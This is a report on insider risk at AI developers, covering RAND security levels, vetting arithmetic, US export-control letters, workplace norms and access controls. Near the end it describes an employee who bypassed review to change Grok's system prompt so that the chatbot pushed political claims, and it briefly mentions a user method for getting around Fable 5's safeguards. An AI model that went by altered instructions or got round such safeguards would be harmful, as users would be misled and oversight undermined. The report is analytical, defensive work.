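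Because most known insiders became harmful after they joined, checks have to continue during employment. Colleagues may notice a change before it appears in any database. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information out of their organisations. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Some of this may be hindsight, since people remember a colleague's odd behaviour more easily after an arrest.

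### The RAND security levels

Those figures come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report that defines five security levels based on interviews with about 30 experts. Each level describes the attackers a system could probably withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale to the techniques and know-how behind the models. These are harder to protect than weights because an employee can remember them and pass them on in a short conversation.

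Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main personnel measures for weights | Main additions for know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new staff | None |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Regular training and fake phishing emails | Formal exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Background checks for all; extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights or sensitive systems | Screening of new hires in relevant roles; software that looks for unusual behaviour |
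| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A two-tier insider programme; occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors | Reporting of relationships that could lead to coercion; approval for foreign travel |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No one alone with the system; protection for people who handle sensitive material | Cleared staff only; no routine sharing with foreign nationals; possibly housing on site |

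Background checks on all staff first appear at level 3. RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest remaining risks for a company at level 2, even one with good passwords and guarded data centres. At level 4, everyone with access to internal systems comes under a programme like the US government's for classified information, and those with direct access to the weights come under one like the programme for people who handle nuclear weapons. RAND acknowledges that nobody is sure how well integrity tests predict behaviour, though some kinds have deterred misconduct.

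Level 4 also covers risks from investors and senior officials, which ordinary background checks on junior staff don't address. The company vets its investors so that they can't push it into weakening security, and it tells employees how to report to the FBI any suspected illegitimate access involving a senior company official.

RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve level 5. It called for protecting computer systems as strictly as those that hold Top Secret information, but did not say that staff must hold a clearance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go further and would restrict the most valuable know-how to people within a single country's clearance system. They consider clearance an imperfect defence against an agent planted by a foreign state, and would also divide the secrets so that no one person can learn them all. The experts they consulted agreed that personnel security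 is important but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the damage to collaboration and productivity.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the first RAND study and co-wrote the second, proposes a national programme to make level 5 possible within two or three years. He asks US security agencies to design screening for AI staff with sensitive access, if necessary with exemptions from employment law, and cites the US nuclear regulator's rules as a precedent for such exemptions. He also wants faster clearances, so that key employees can receive classified warnings, and a clear way for staff to report threats to the government. People who could undermine a system's security on their own might eventually need special protection.

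Nevo wants the government to help partly because a developer falls behind its rivals if it alone spends heavily on security. This seems especially true of vetting, since a company that takes three months to clear an engineer may lose her to a rival that takes three days.

Outsiders know little about how developers vet their staff in 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that many developers already have the measures for levels 1 and 2, and compare level 3 to what security-conscious defence contractors do. Nevo was less impressed by the plans that Google DeepMind and OpenAI published in 2025. DeepMind planned only level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and by his reading OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies may do more than they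 promise, and may have changed their plans since then.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, 5 of whom are malicious. Its screen catches 80% of malicious people and wrongly flags 5% of the others, which would be a good result for any test of human intentions. The expected numbers are:

malicious staff flagged: 0.80 × 5 = 4

innocent staff flagged: 0.05 × 4,995 ≈ 250

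share of flags that are right: 4 / 254 ≈ 1.6%

The screen flags about 254 people, of whom about 250 are innocent. Innocent staff outnumber malicious staff by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among innocent staff produces far more false flags than there are malicious staff. For half the flags to be right, the screen could wrongly flag only about 0.08% of innocent staff.

Nobody knows how many malicious people a developer employs. If there were 50 instead of 5, about 14% of flags would be correct, which is still far too few to justify dismissing someone because of a flag alone.

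The screen is still useful because a flagged employee is about 16 times as likely to be malicious as the average employee. The company could pause her most dangerous access while keeping her on full pay, have someone outside her team investigate, and tell her what the concern is unless this would ruin the investigation. It should also record how each case ends so that it can learn how often the screen is wrong.

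A second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, would raise the share of flags that are correct to about 20%. But it would miss a fifth of the malicious people the first check caught, so the two together would catch only 64%. Real checks are seldom independent. If the first screen flags an engineer because her brother lives in Beijing, the second probably will too.

A better remedy is to give fewer people access to sensitive assets such as model weights. If only 100 people can reach the weights, the screen wrongly flags about 5 of them. The flags are no more accurate than before, but a small team can investigate 5 cases properly. The company also needs to limit what those 100 people can do, since the screen misses one malicious person in five.

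Repeated screening increases the number of people wrongly flagged. If each six-monthly check flags 5% of innocent employees at random, about a third of them will be flagged at least once in four years. A manager who wants to get rid of an awkward safety tester could then wait for a flag. The people who review flags should not answer to the flagged employee's manager, and they should treat similar cases alike.

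### The memorandum and the letter

The US government became directly involved in early June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI. These may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence on threats and testing defences together. The memorandum does not require companies to accept help or agencies to offer help with vetting.

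Government agencies can see intelligence records that private background-check firms cannot, so their help could be valuable. But the government is also a large customer, and in the same memorandum the White House ordered agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. A developer that accepts help with vetting should ask for written criteria, so that vetting meant to find spies is not also used to identify employees who might object to military work.

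On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. News Times (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for all customers.

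Neither Anthropic nor the lawyers who analysed the letter reported any suspicion of the company's staff. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way for users to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Foreign employees lost access because the deemed-export rule in US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country.

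The legal basis was new and possibly weak. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also said that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

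In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not exempt them for Fable 5. Four days later he withdrew the restrictions on both models. The notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, expressly ended the licence requirement for deemed exports. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

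The restriction on Anthropic's foreign staff lasted two weeks for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5. The withdrawal applied only to those models, and Just Security warns that the government could impose the same restriction on a future model from any developer. Foreign researchers choosing between an American employer and one elsewhere have to take this risk into account.

### Should foreign nationals have access?

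The June letter revived an older proposal. Just Security cites a report in The Information that administration officials had considered barring foreign employees of US developers from frontier models, but left the idea out of an executive order issued on 2 June because industry objected.

The argument for a bar starts from espionage. A US jury has convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets, and the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted saw human spying as the greatest threat to developers' know-how. China recruits foreign-trained researchers through state talent programmes. It can also pressure their relatives at home, which a background check in California may not reveal. A bar is quick to apply and doesn't depend on anyone judging character correctly.

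But barring foreign nationals is also a form of screening, and a very inaccurate one. Suppose that 2,000 of the 5,000 staff are foreign nationals, including 4 of the 5 malicious people. Barring all 2,000 stops the same 4 people as the earlier screen and leaves the fifth, a US citizen, with access. It also excludes 1,996 innocent people, so only 0.2% of those excluded are malicious.

If foreign staff were barred, the industry would also lose many of its best people. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Separately, 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. These figures overstate how many people a bar would affect, because they include naturalised citizens and, in the first case, Americans who studied overseas. Developers do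 not publish their own numbers. A bar would still clearly affect a large share of the field, and some of those it drove out would lose access to the weights but take their knowledge of how the models were trained to a foreign competitor.

Federal law limits what a developer may do on its own initiative. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and the Immigration and Nationality Act protects many permanent residents and refugees from discrimination based on citizenship. Both make exceptions for certain government requirements. People on temporary visas have less protection against citizenship rules, but a company that denied Chinese-born Americans access to its models because of their birthplace would almost certainly be breaking the law. The safest course is to ask everyone in the same job the same questions about foreign ties.

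Just Security proposes a middle way, based on what defence contractors and chipmakers already do. Each developer would write a technology control plan setting out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Vetting would be stricter for people with more dangerous access, and would consider a person's contacts and conduct, not just nationality.

Export rules would still require companies to consider nationality in some cases. Licence exceptions let a company share certain controlled technology with nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The company would have to apply for a licence for each Chinese employee and keep that person away from the controlled work while it waited. US policy is to refuse all licences for sharing technical data about weapons with Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore expects developers to keep some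 employees out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, while letting them use the model for other work.

This is a much better plan than a bar on foreign staff because it concentrates the burden on a small number of jobs, but it doesn't remove the unfairness. An engineer who calls her parents in Shanghai every week has "continuing contact" with foreign nationals, so a reviewer who only counts contacts will end up sorting people by birthplace. The reviewer has to ask whether anyone has used the contact to seek information or apply pressure, which takes time and skill and depends on employees feeling safe enough to report an approach.

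### What a clean record leaves out

Vetting is meant to identify ties and past conduct that make someone more likely to betray their employer. Even perfect vetting would help little in predicting carelessness, and almost not at all in predicting whether someone will serve the public by reporting a danger or refusing a harmful order.

Background checks can favour the candidate who is less likely to resist pressure from executives. For example, two people might apply to test a model's safety. One has no debts, no relatives abroad and excellent references, and has always done what her managers asked. The other has a large loan and a brother in Beijing, and once held up a product launch because a test had failed. A vetting officer would have good reason to prefer the first, but the public would be better off with the second if executives later wanted a bad result left out of a report to a regulator.

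## Training and workplace norms

Staff keep changing after they join, and the norms they learn at work can raise or lower k, the moral cost of misconduct. Monitoring deters people only if they think they may be caught, but norms they have internalised also guide them when they are alone.

### How a norm becomes a person's own

Armies have long experience of instilling norms in new members. On their first day at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, new cadets have their hair cut off, exchange their clothes for a uniform, and repeat one sentence to an older cadet until they get it exactly right. Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, use the academy as an example of an employer that tries to change what people want, instead of only paying them to behave. They explain the harshness partly by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their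 actions and beliefs conflict. A cadet who has put up with such treatment, apparently by choice, concludes that being an officer must matter a great deal to her.

Comrades then reinforce the lesson. A study of American combat troops in the Second World War, which Akerlof and Kranton cite, found that recruits at first acted bravely because they feared ridicule. Later they came to believe in the standard of bravery, and it worked like a conscience. In the model of misconduct, ridicule is part of the penalty F, so it deters cowardice only if somebody might see it. Once a soldier believes in the standard, the standard becomes part of k.

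Companies use milder versions of these methods. New staff learn the norm in an induction course, see a senior colleague apply it in daily work, and hear stories about past disasters that show what it requires in a hard case. They then learn from promotions whether the company means it. If a developer praises careful testing in its induction course but promotes a manager who skipped tests to meet a deadline, newcomers will learn more from the promotion than from the course.

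### The forest rangers

The best-known study of how this works in a government agency is Herbert Kaufman's *The Forest Ranger* (1960). In the 1950s, US Forest Service rangers managed public land in remote districts, far from their superiors. Ranchers, miners and timber companies all wanted things from them. The Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the book, *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, describes the risk that rangers would "go native" and care more about their neighbours' wishes than about the Service's. Kaufman studied five rangers in different parts of the country and found that the Service remained remarkably cohesive.

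Part of the explanation was ordinary control. The Service set out many decisions in advance in a manual, and rangers had to keep detailed journals that would reveal any departure from it. But the Service also screened recruits for people who would fit in, trained them in its methods, and consulted them before announcing a policy so they could raise disagreements early. According to O'Leary's summary of the book in *When a Career Public Servant Sues the Agency He Loves* (2009), the typical ranger valued the organisation more than getting his own way.

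Frequent transfers gave Forest Service rangers wide experience and kept them from growing too close to local interests. According to Daina Apple's *Changing Social and Legal Forces Affecting the Management of National Forests* (1997), transfers also made the Service the one constant in a ranger's life. Kaufman called the result voluntary conformity. Rangers felt they were using their own judgement, and their superiors generally approved of what they did.

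Evidence from five rangers in one agency is not enough to tell how much of this came from training, from the journals, or from hiring foresters who already thought alike. Still, a safety tester who works inside a product team is in a similar position to the rangers. After two years with the same colleagues, she may start to think of their release date as her own. A developer could move testers between teams every year or so, though it would lose some of the tester's knowledge of a particular model with each move.

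### Identity and the moral cost of misconduct

Akerlof and Kranton put this kind of motivation into an economic model. A worker's satisfaction U is

U = ln y − e + I − t|e* − e|

where y is her income, e her effort, and I the satisfaction she gets from seeing herself as a certain kind of person. The ideal effort for that kind of person is e*, and t measures how much it hurts to fall short of the ideal or depart from it in any other way. An insider, who identifies with the firm, thinks she ought to work hard. An outsider thinks she ought to do as little as possible.

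Suppose that effort is either 1 or 0, and that t is 0.4. The effort of hard work lowers an insider's satisfaction by 1, but slacking lowers it by 0.4 because she loses self-respect, so she needs only 0.6 in extra satisfaction from pay to work hard. Hard work lowers an outsider's satisfaction by 1 because of the effort and by another 0.4 because she is working for people she does not identify with, so she needs 1.4. If the firm could see effort and pay for it directly, it would have to pay the insider about 1.8 times as much for hard work as for slacking, and the outsider about 4 times as much.

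The last term in the formula, k, is the satisfaction a person loses by acting against her moral standards. It equals how much she cares about being a certain kind of person (t) multiplied by how far the act departs from what that kind of person would do. Training can therefore raise k by making an engineer care more about being a responsible engineer, or by convincing her that a responsible engineer never approves code she has not read.

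Identity also complicates monitoring. Akerlof and Kranton assume that workers come to see themselves as outsiders when a supervisor reports on them to management. When the supervisor does not, they identify with their work group, whose standard of effort is usually lower than the firm wants but may be higher than an outsider's.

Suppose an engineer refuses a $10 million bribe for the model weights because the expected penalty of $6 million and her scruples, which are equivalent to another $4 million, are just enough to deter her. The company then monitors her more closely, which raises the detection rate from 0.3 to 0.4 and the expected penalty to $8 million. If she resents the monitoring so much that her scruples fall to $1 million, the total deterrent drops from $10 million to $9 million, and she takes the bribe.

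The evidence for this part of the theory is mainly descriptions of working life. One steelworker who hated his foreman sometimes put a small dent in the steel to see if it would get through. In a wire factory, a worker whose supervisor would not let him buy a screwdriver hammered an expensive spare part to pieces. These cases show that resentment can lead to sabotage, but not how often monitoring causes it. Engineers would probably resent a manager who reads one person's messages much more than a log that covers everyone with access, including executives.

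### What happens to public spirit after hiring

Employers can also weaken the motives they hired people for. Kjeldsen and Jacobsen (2013), in *Public Service Motivation and Employment Sector*, surveyed Danish physiotherapy students before and after they started their first job. Physiotherapists do similar work in public and private organisations, and the government pays for much of it in both, which makes the comparison fairer than most. The students' public service motivation did not predict whether they wanted a public job or whether they got one. It fell sharply once they started work, and more in private jobs than in public ones.

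If other professions are similar, public employees may report more public spirit than private ones partly because their workplaces preserve more of it. But the study did not randomly assign graduates to jobs or follow a similar group who stayed out of work. Some of the fall may have occurred because students became less idealistic as they grew older.

A fall is not always a bad sign either. In a related panel of social workers, Kjeldsen (2012), in *Dynamics of Public Service Motivation*, found that compassion fell after they started work, commitment to the public interest hardly changed, and the wish to improve policy grew. Seven of the public-sector social workers she interviewed said that colleagues and managers had immediately taught them not to use "the pity argument", which meant asking for help for a client because they felt sorry for him. They had become less compassionate towards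 individual clients, but perhaps they also treated clients more fairly as a result.

An AI developer that hires people for their public spirit should check a year later whether they still have it. It should also look at what they do, since a tester who has lost some enthusiasm may have become better at testing.

### Codes, stories and reminders

The easiest way to teach ethics is to give people a code to read. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, has had one since 1972. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer and to say what they would do in 11 situations. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others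 read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when regulators were testing them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write software that evaded a test, as were 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

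The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest effect. In a scenario about the duty to report a problem, 71% of professionals who had seen the code chose the more popular answer, compared with 59% of those who had not, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The comparison group had also been told that ethics mattered at the company. Even so, these results give reason to doubt that a code changes behaviour by itself.

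Stories about real cases may work better. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards would have written the software, compared with 12 of the 44 who did not mention it. This is only weak evidence, since students who follow the news may be more careful anyway, but acting on it would take a developer little effort. A new engineer could spend an hour studying a real incident, including who noticed the problem, what they did about it and who got hurt.

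A workplace can also teach people to be less honest. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) randomly assigned 128 employees of a large international bank to answer questions about either their jobs or topics such as watching television. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, with about $20 at stake on each toss. They would be paid only if their reported winnings were at least as high as those of a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial.

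Bankers who had not been thinking about work reported winning 51.6% of tosses, which is about what honest people would report. Those who had been thinking about work reported winning 58.2%. If nobody reported a win as a loss, the second group reported about 16% of their losing tosses as wins. Similar questions had no significant effect on 133 employees in other industries. The bankers who had thought about work also agreed more strongly that financial success determines social status, which may help explain why they cheated.

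Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, later repeated the test elsewhere and did not reproduce the result. They approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. Many of the institutions worried about bad findings, and Rahwan and colleagues expected that only banks with a sound culture had let them in. The first result may therefore hold for only some banks, and neither study can show how common the problem is.

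AI developers with a bad workplace culture have the most reason to refuse a study, so studies of developers that volunteer will tend to make the industry look better than it is.

Cohn and colleagues suggested that bankers swear a professional oath, supported by ethics training, and that banks stop rewarding dishonesty. The University of Zurich (2014) acknowledged in its summary of their work that the oath still had to be tested. Changing the rewards looks more likely to work than an oath, given how little difference the ACM code made.

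### What AI developers teach

Developers tell their staff that the work is for everyone's benefit. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said its primary duty was to humanity. It also promised that if a safety-minded project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Such a statement probably has little effect on an engineer's daily work. It may matter more in a dispute, because an employee who objects to an order can point to a promise the executives themselves made.

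Drills teach people what to do when there is no time to look up the policy. In the 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised exercises for incidents such as a theft of model weights or a pause in training. Pausing is hard to practise. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023), a forum post about safety plans at AI companies, points out that managers find it awkward to leave people with nothing to do, and that employees who fear for their jobs will press them not to stop. A useful drill would therefore give each team other work during the pause and tell them in advance that their jobs were safe.

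Outsiders know most about the courses on espionage. Mint reported in 2026 that OpenAI warns its staff about strangers who might offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them. In one scenario, a spy brings a child to a San Francisco playground and befriends an employee who is there with their own child. The company tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use screen protectors on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

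OpenAI's trainers also tell a story about foreign spies who sent a blonde woman with champagne to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia. When he turned her away, they sent a redhead, and then a young man. The story is easy to remember and teaches employees that a spy who fails once will try something else. The report does not say whether employees who took the course reported more approaches, which would be the obvious way to measure its effect.

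Keeping model weights away from spies protects the public as well as the company, but a habit of telling outsiders nothing may protect only the company. One way to distinguish these norms is to ask who is harmed when someone breaks them. An engineer who leaves a password on a whiteboard may let a thief take a dangerous model and harm strangers. Telling a regulator that a manager cut a safety test short harms the company but makes the public safer.

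Employees trained to guard against spies may not see that reporting a danger to a permitted outsider is different from leaking secrets. The same course should tell them which outsiders they are allowed to talk to about a danger, and that doing so is not a betrayal. Otherwise, the more effective the training is, the less likely employees will be to speak up when the public needs to know.

### When loyalty goes to the organisation

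The Forest Service later ran into this problem. From 1969 its critics complained that it cared too much about timber and grazing and too little about wildlife and recreation. Daina Apple describes research from the 1980s which found that rangers were so committed to the Service that they avoided pursuing the conflicting goals of the groups they were supposed to serve. By then, new environmental laws had pushed the Service to hire wildlife and fisheries biologists, who often challenged its decisions. Colleagues sometimes saw this as disloyal.

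Claude Ferguson joined the Forest Service in 1940, while still at school, and worked in forests across the Midwest. In the early 1970s his successor as supervisor of the Hoosier National Forest in Indiana decided to open trails there for motorcycles and other off-road vehicles, although written comments from the public ran 20 to 1 against. Ferguson believed that the trails broke the Service's own rules and might get a child killed. He secretly helped a conservation group draft its appeal, then openly gave evidence against his employer in court. In October 1974 the court ordered a halt to the trails.

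He was subject to two conflicting sets of norms. Forest Service rules forbade employees to air disagreements in the press under any circumstances, while the code of ethics for all government staff required them to put moral principle and country above loyalty to their department. O'Leary, who relies heavily on his own account, presents him as working against an organisation he loved. Anyone who agrees with Finer that officials must answer to elected representatives will be uneasy about what he did in secret. But his conscience seems to have come largely from his training. He said the trails made him "professionally sick", and he judged them by the standards of a forester.

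Suppose an executive orders an engineer to delete a bad test result. If she sees herself mainly as a member of the company, refusing feels like letting her colleagues down, which raises r, the burden of refusing. Her k is higher if she sees herself mainly as a member of a profession that does not falsify results, because deleting the file would then betray that profession. A developer that wants staff to serve the public should encourage this professional identity, for example by letting them publish, attend conferences and belong to professional bodies. This will make employees harder to command, which is difficult for a company in a race to accept.

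### Fast growth and frequent moves

Newcomers learn norms mostly from the people around them, so a company that grows quickly can have too few people to teach them. Suppose that 90% of a company's staff report their own mistakes. The company doubles in size, and newcomers adopt the habit at two-thirds of the rate they see around them, so 60% of them do. The share across the whole company falls to 75%, whereas growth of 10% would have lowered it only to about 87%. If the company doubles again, only half of the next newcomers adopt the habit, and the share falls to 62.5%. These rates are invented, and some newcomers will pick up the habit later, but the doublings are realistic, since Anthropic's staff more than doubled twice in 21 months.

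The forum post on safety plans advises companies to stay small until they have a good culture and a plan for keeping it as they grow. It's too late for the leading developers to follow this advice. They could still limit how many new people join the teams that handle model weights or decide on releases, and let other teams grow faster.

AI staff also change employers often. The Forest Service moved its rangers within one organisation, which tied them more closely to it. A researcher who goes from OpenAI to Anthropic to Google has no such tie, and if one company adopts strict rules, she can leave for one with looser rules. Mint notes that these moves can also leak secrets. However, a researcher who expects to change jobs has less reason to be loyal to a bad employer. Her friends and reputation are spread across the field, so she can carry its good norms from job to job, but also its bad ones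 if, for example, most researchers think that cutting tests short is normal.

### Why nuclear power and aviation did better

Some industries have kept strong safety norms for decades. Researchers call the best of them high-reliability organisations, which do complicated and dangerous work with very few serious failures. The usual examples are nuclear power plants, air traffic control and nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* notes that the carriers depend on 18-year-olds with about six months of training, so a safety culture can survive frequent turnover. However, a carrier's crew stays about the same size and always includes experienced sailors who can teach the new ones.

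These fields have other advantages that AI developers mostly lack. A pilot may die as a result of a serious mistake, while an AI tester who misses a flaw will probably never meet the people it harms. Pilots also use simulators to practise responding to failures that engineers already understand well. AI developers have to prepare for failures in models that did not exist a year ago, and may not notice a failure for months.

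Outside institutions helped as well. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and reporting often protects them from a penalty. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear operators set up a joint institute to inspect one another's plants, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against every operator.

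Without advantages like these, progress is slower. The forum post describes a hospital group in Iowa that tried to copy high-reliability organisations and reported far fewer serious safety events after about eight years. Anthropic is only about five years old, and hospitals have the advantage of finding out quickly when a patient dies. Even so, the writer was not sure whether to believe the hospital group's figures. The post also recounts a conversation with a former worker at a biology lab, where regulation was strict but staff did as little safety work as they could get away with, and managers argued for the lowest risk category they could defend.

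An AI developer could set up confidential reporting of mistakes on its own within a few months. The nuclear industry's joint inspections would be harder to copy. Nuclear plants in different states rarely compete for customers, but an inspector from a rival AI company would see the methods that courses on espionage teach staff to hide, so inspectors would have to come from somewhere other than a rival company.

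## Limiting access and monitoring staff

Training never reaches everyone, and one person is enough to steal a set of model weights. Developers therefore also limit what their staff can do and record what they have done. Monitoring raises the chance of detection, but it deters only people who fear the penalty. Access limits also stop people who do not fear it, by preventing them from opening the files they want to copy.

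The difference between limiting access and monitoring staff matters most when penalties are light. In September 2026 a judge sentenced a former Google engineer to just under a year in prison for stealing AI secrets. Suppose an engineer expects a similar sentence and puts the total cost of being caught, including the loss of her career, at $5 million. If it would take another $4 million to overcome her scruples, she will accept a $10 million bribe for the model weights even if she is certain to be caught. More monitoring won't deter her, so the company has to keep the weights out of her reach.

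### What each control stops

The basic rule is to give people only the access their current job requires. An engineer who works on the payment page then cannot open the weights, so bribing or threatening her for them is pointless. The rule also limits the damage from carelessness, because a stolen password gives access only to what its owner could open. But permissions accumulate as people change teams, and Martin and Mercer note that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. Someone has to review the permissions every few months and check who still needs them. The work is dull, and managers are tempted to approve everything because a refusal slows down their own team.

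Separating projects means that staff on one project can't read another project's code, documents or messages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this the central principle for protecting know-how because it reduces the number of places where a secret is kept and the number of people who know all of it.

Requiring a second person's approval stops anyone from taking a dangerous step alone, such as copying weights or changing a model's instructions. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would make a harmful change. If approvers are chosen at random and always understand what they approve, only one pair of requester and approver in a million would let a harmful change through. But if approvers approve half of all requests without reading them, an employee acting alone could get a harmful change through half the time.

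In May 2025, Anthropic announced two-person approval for access to its model weights in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*. It also capped how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a low cap gives security staff time to react. At 10 gigabytes a day, for example, transferring 2 terabytes out would take 200 days. However, Anthropic's safety policy at the time excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the company had to protect against.

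Logs record who opened or changed what, and when. They don't block any action, but they let engineers find and reverse a bad change, whether it was a mistake or misconduct. They also deter misconduct by staff who expect someone to read them. A company needs to keep a copy of the log that the people whose actions it records can't edit.

Reviewers, helped by software, then look for unusual activity, such as a very large download or searches unrelated to a person's job. In March 2024, OpenAI was advertising for an insider-risk lead to combine data from several sources, investigate suspicious activity, and work with the legal and HR departments. As with background checks, most alerts will concern innocent people.

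Removing access promptly matters when people leave, change roles or come under serious suspicion. The company has no reason to wait in the first two cases. The decision is harder with a suspect, because cutting off access limits the loss but also warns the suspect, who may destroy evidence.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. xAI said in a statement on X that at about 3:15 that morning someone had changed the bot's system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation, instructing Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that the person had bypassed its review process, but did not name them.

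The company had a warning three months earlier, in February, when users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. That may be true, but a review rule should stop unapproved changes even by employees who haven't absorbed the culture.

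After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. These were sensible measures. A system prompt is short and affects every conversation, so reviewing each change takes little time and can prevent widespread harm.

Review can miss harmful changes. In July, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. The company blamed an update, live for 16 hours, to code outside the model, but did not describe the update as unauthorised. An approver may well have read the change without foreseeing its effects. If so, testing the bot's answers before release would have helped more than requiring another approval.

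### Nineteen months at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. They eventually counted more than 1,000 files about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. During that time, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, and he founded a company in China. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about the job offer or his company, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

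According to the 2024 indictment, Google noticed a new upload by an employee in early December 2023, questioned him, and had him sign a statement that he had deleted the material. On 29 December, it learned that he had presented himself as a start-up's chief executive at a conference in Beijing. It then suspended his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first of them. Google's records were good enough to reconstruct the theft, but it seems nobody had looked at them closely. One sensible rule would be to search a person's whole network history as soon as a first unexplained upload is found.

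The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* announced that a jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge had thrown out part of the verdict because the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while taking the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand, though MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that Ding is appealing.

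The sentence was 12 months less a day. The judge said the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. If courts generally sentence such thefts this lightly, developers can't rely on criminal law to make F, the penalty that follows detection, large.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Restricting computer access doesn't protect what people say in meetings. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025, with illegally intercepting oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty.

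The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the accused man had no authority to enter the room, which only executives and their assistants could book. The room had no camera at the time. OpenAI installed one in early October, and prosecutors say it filmed him looking behind the television. The company also says it used its own AI to identify him.

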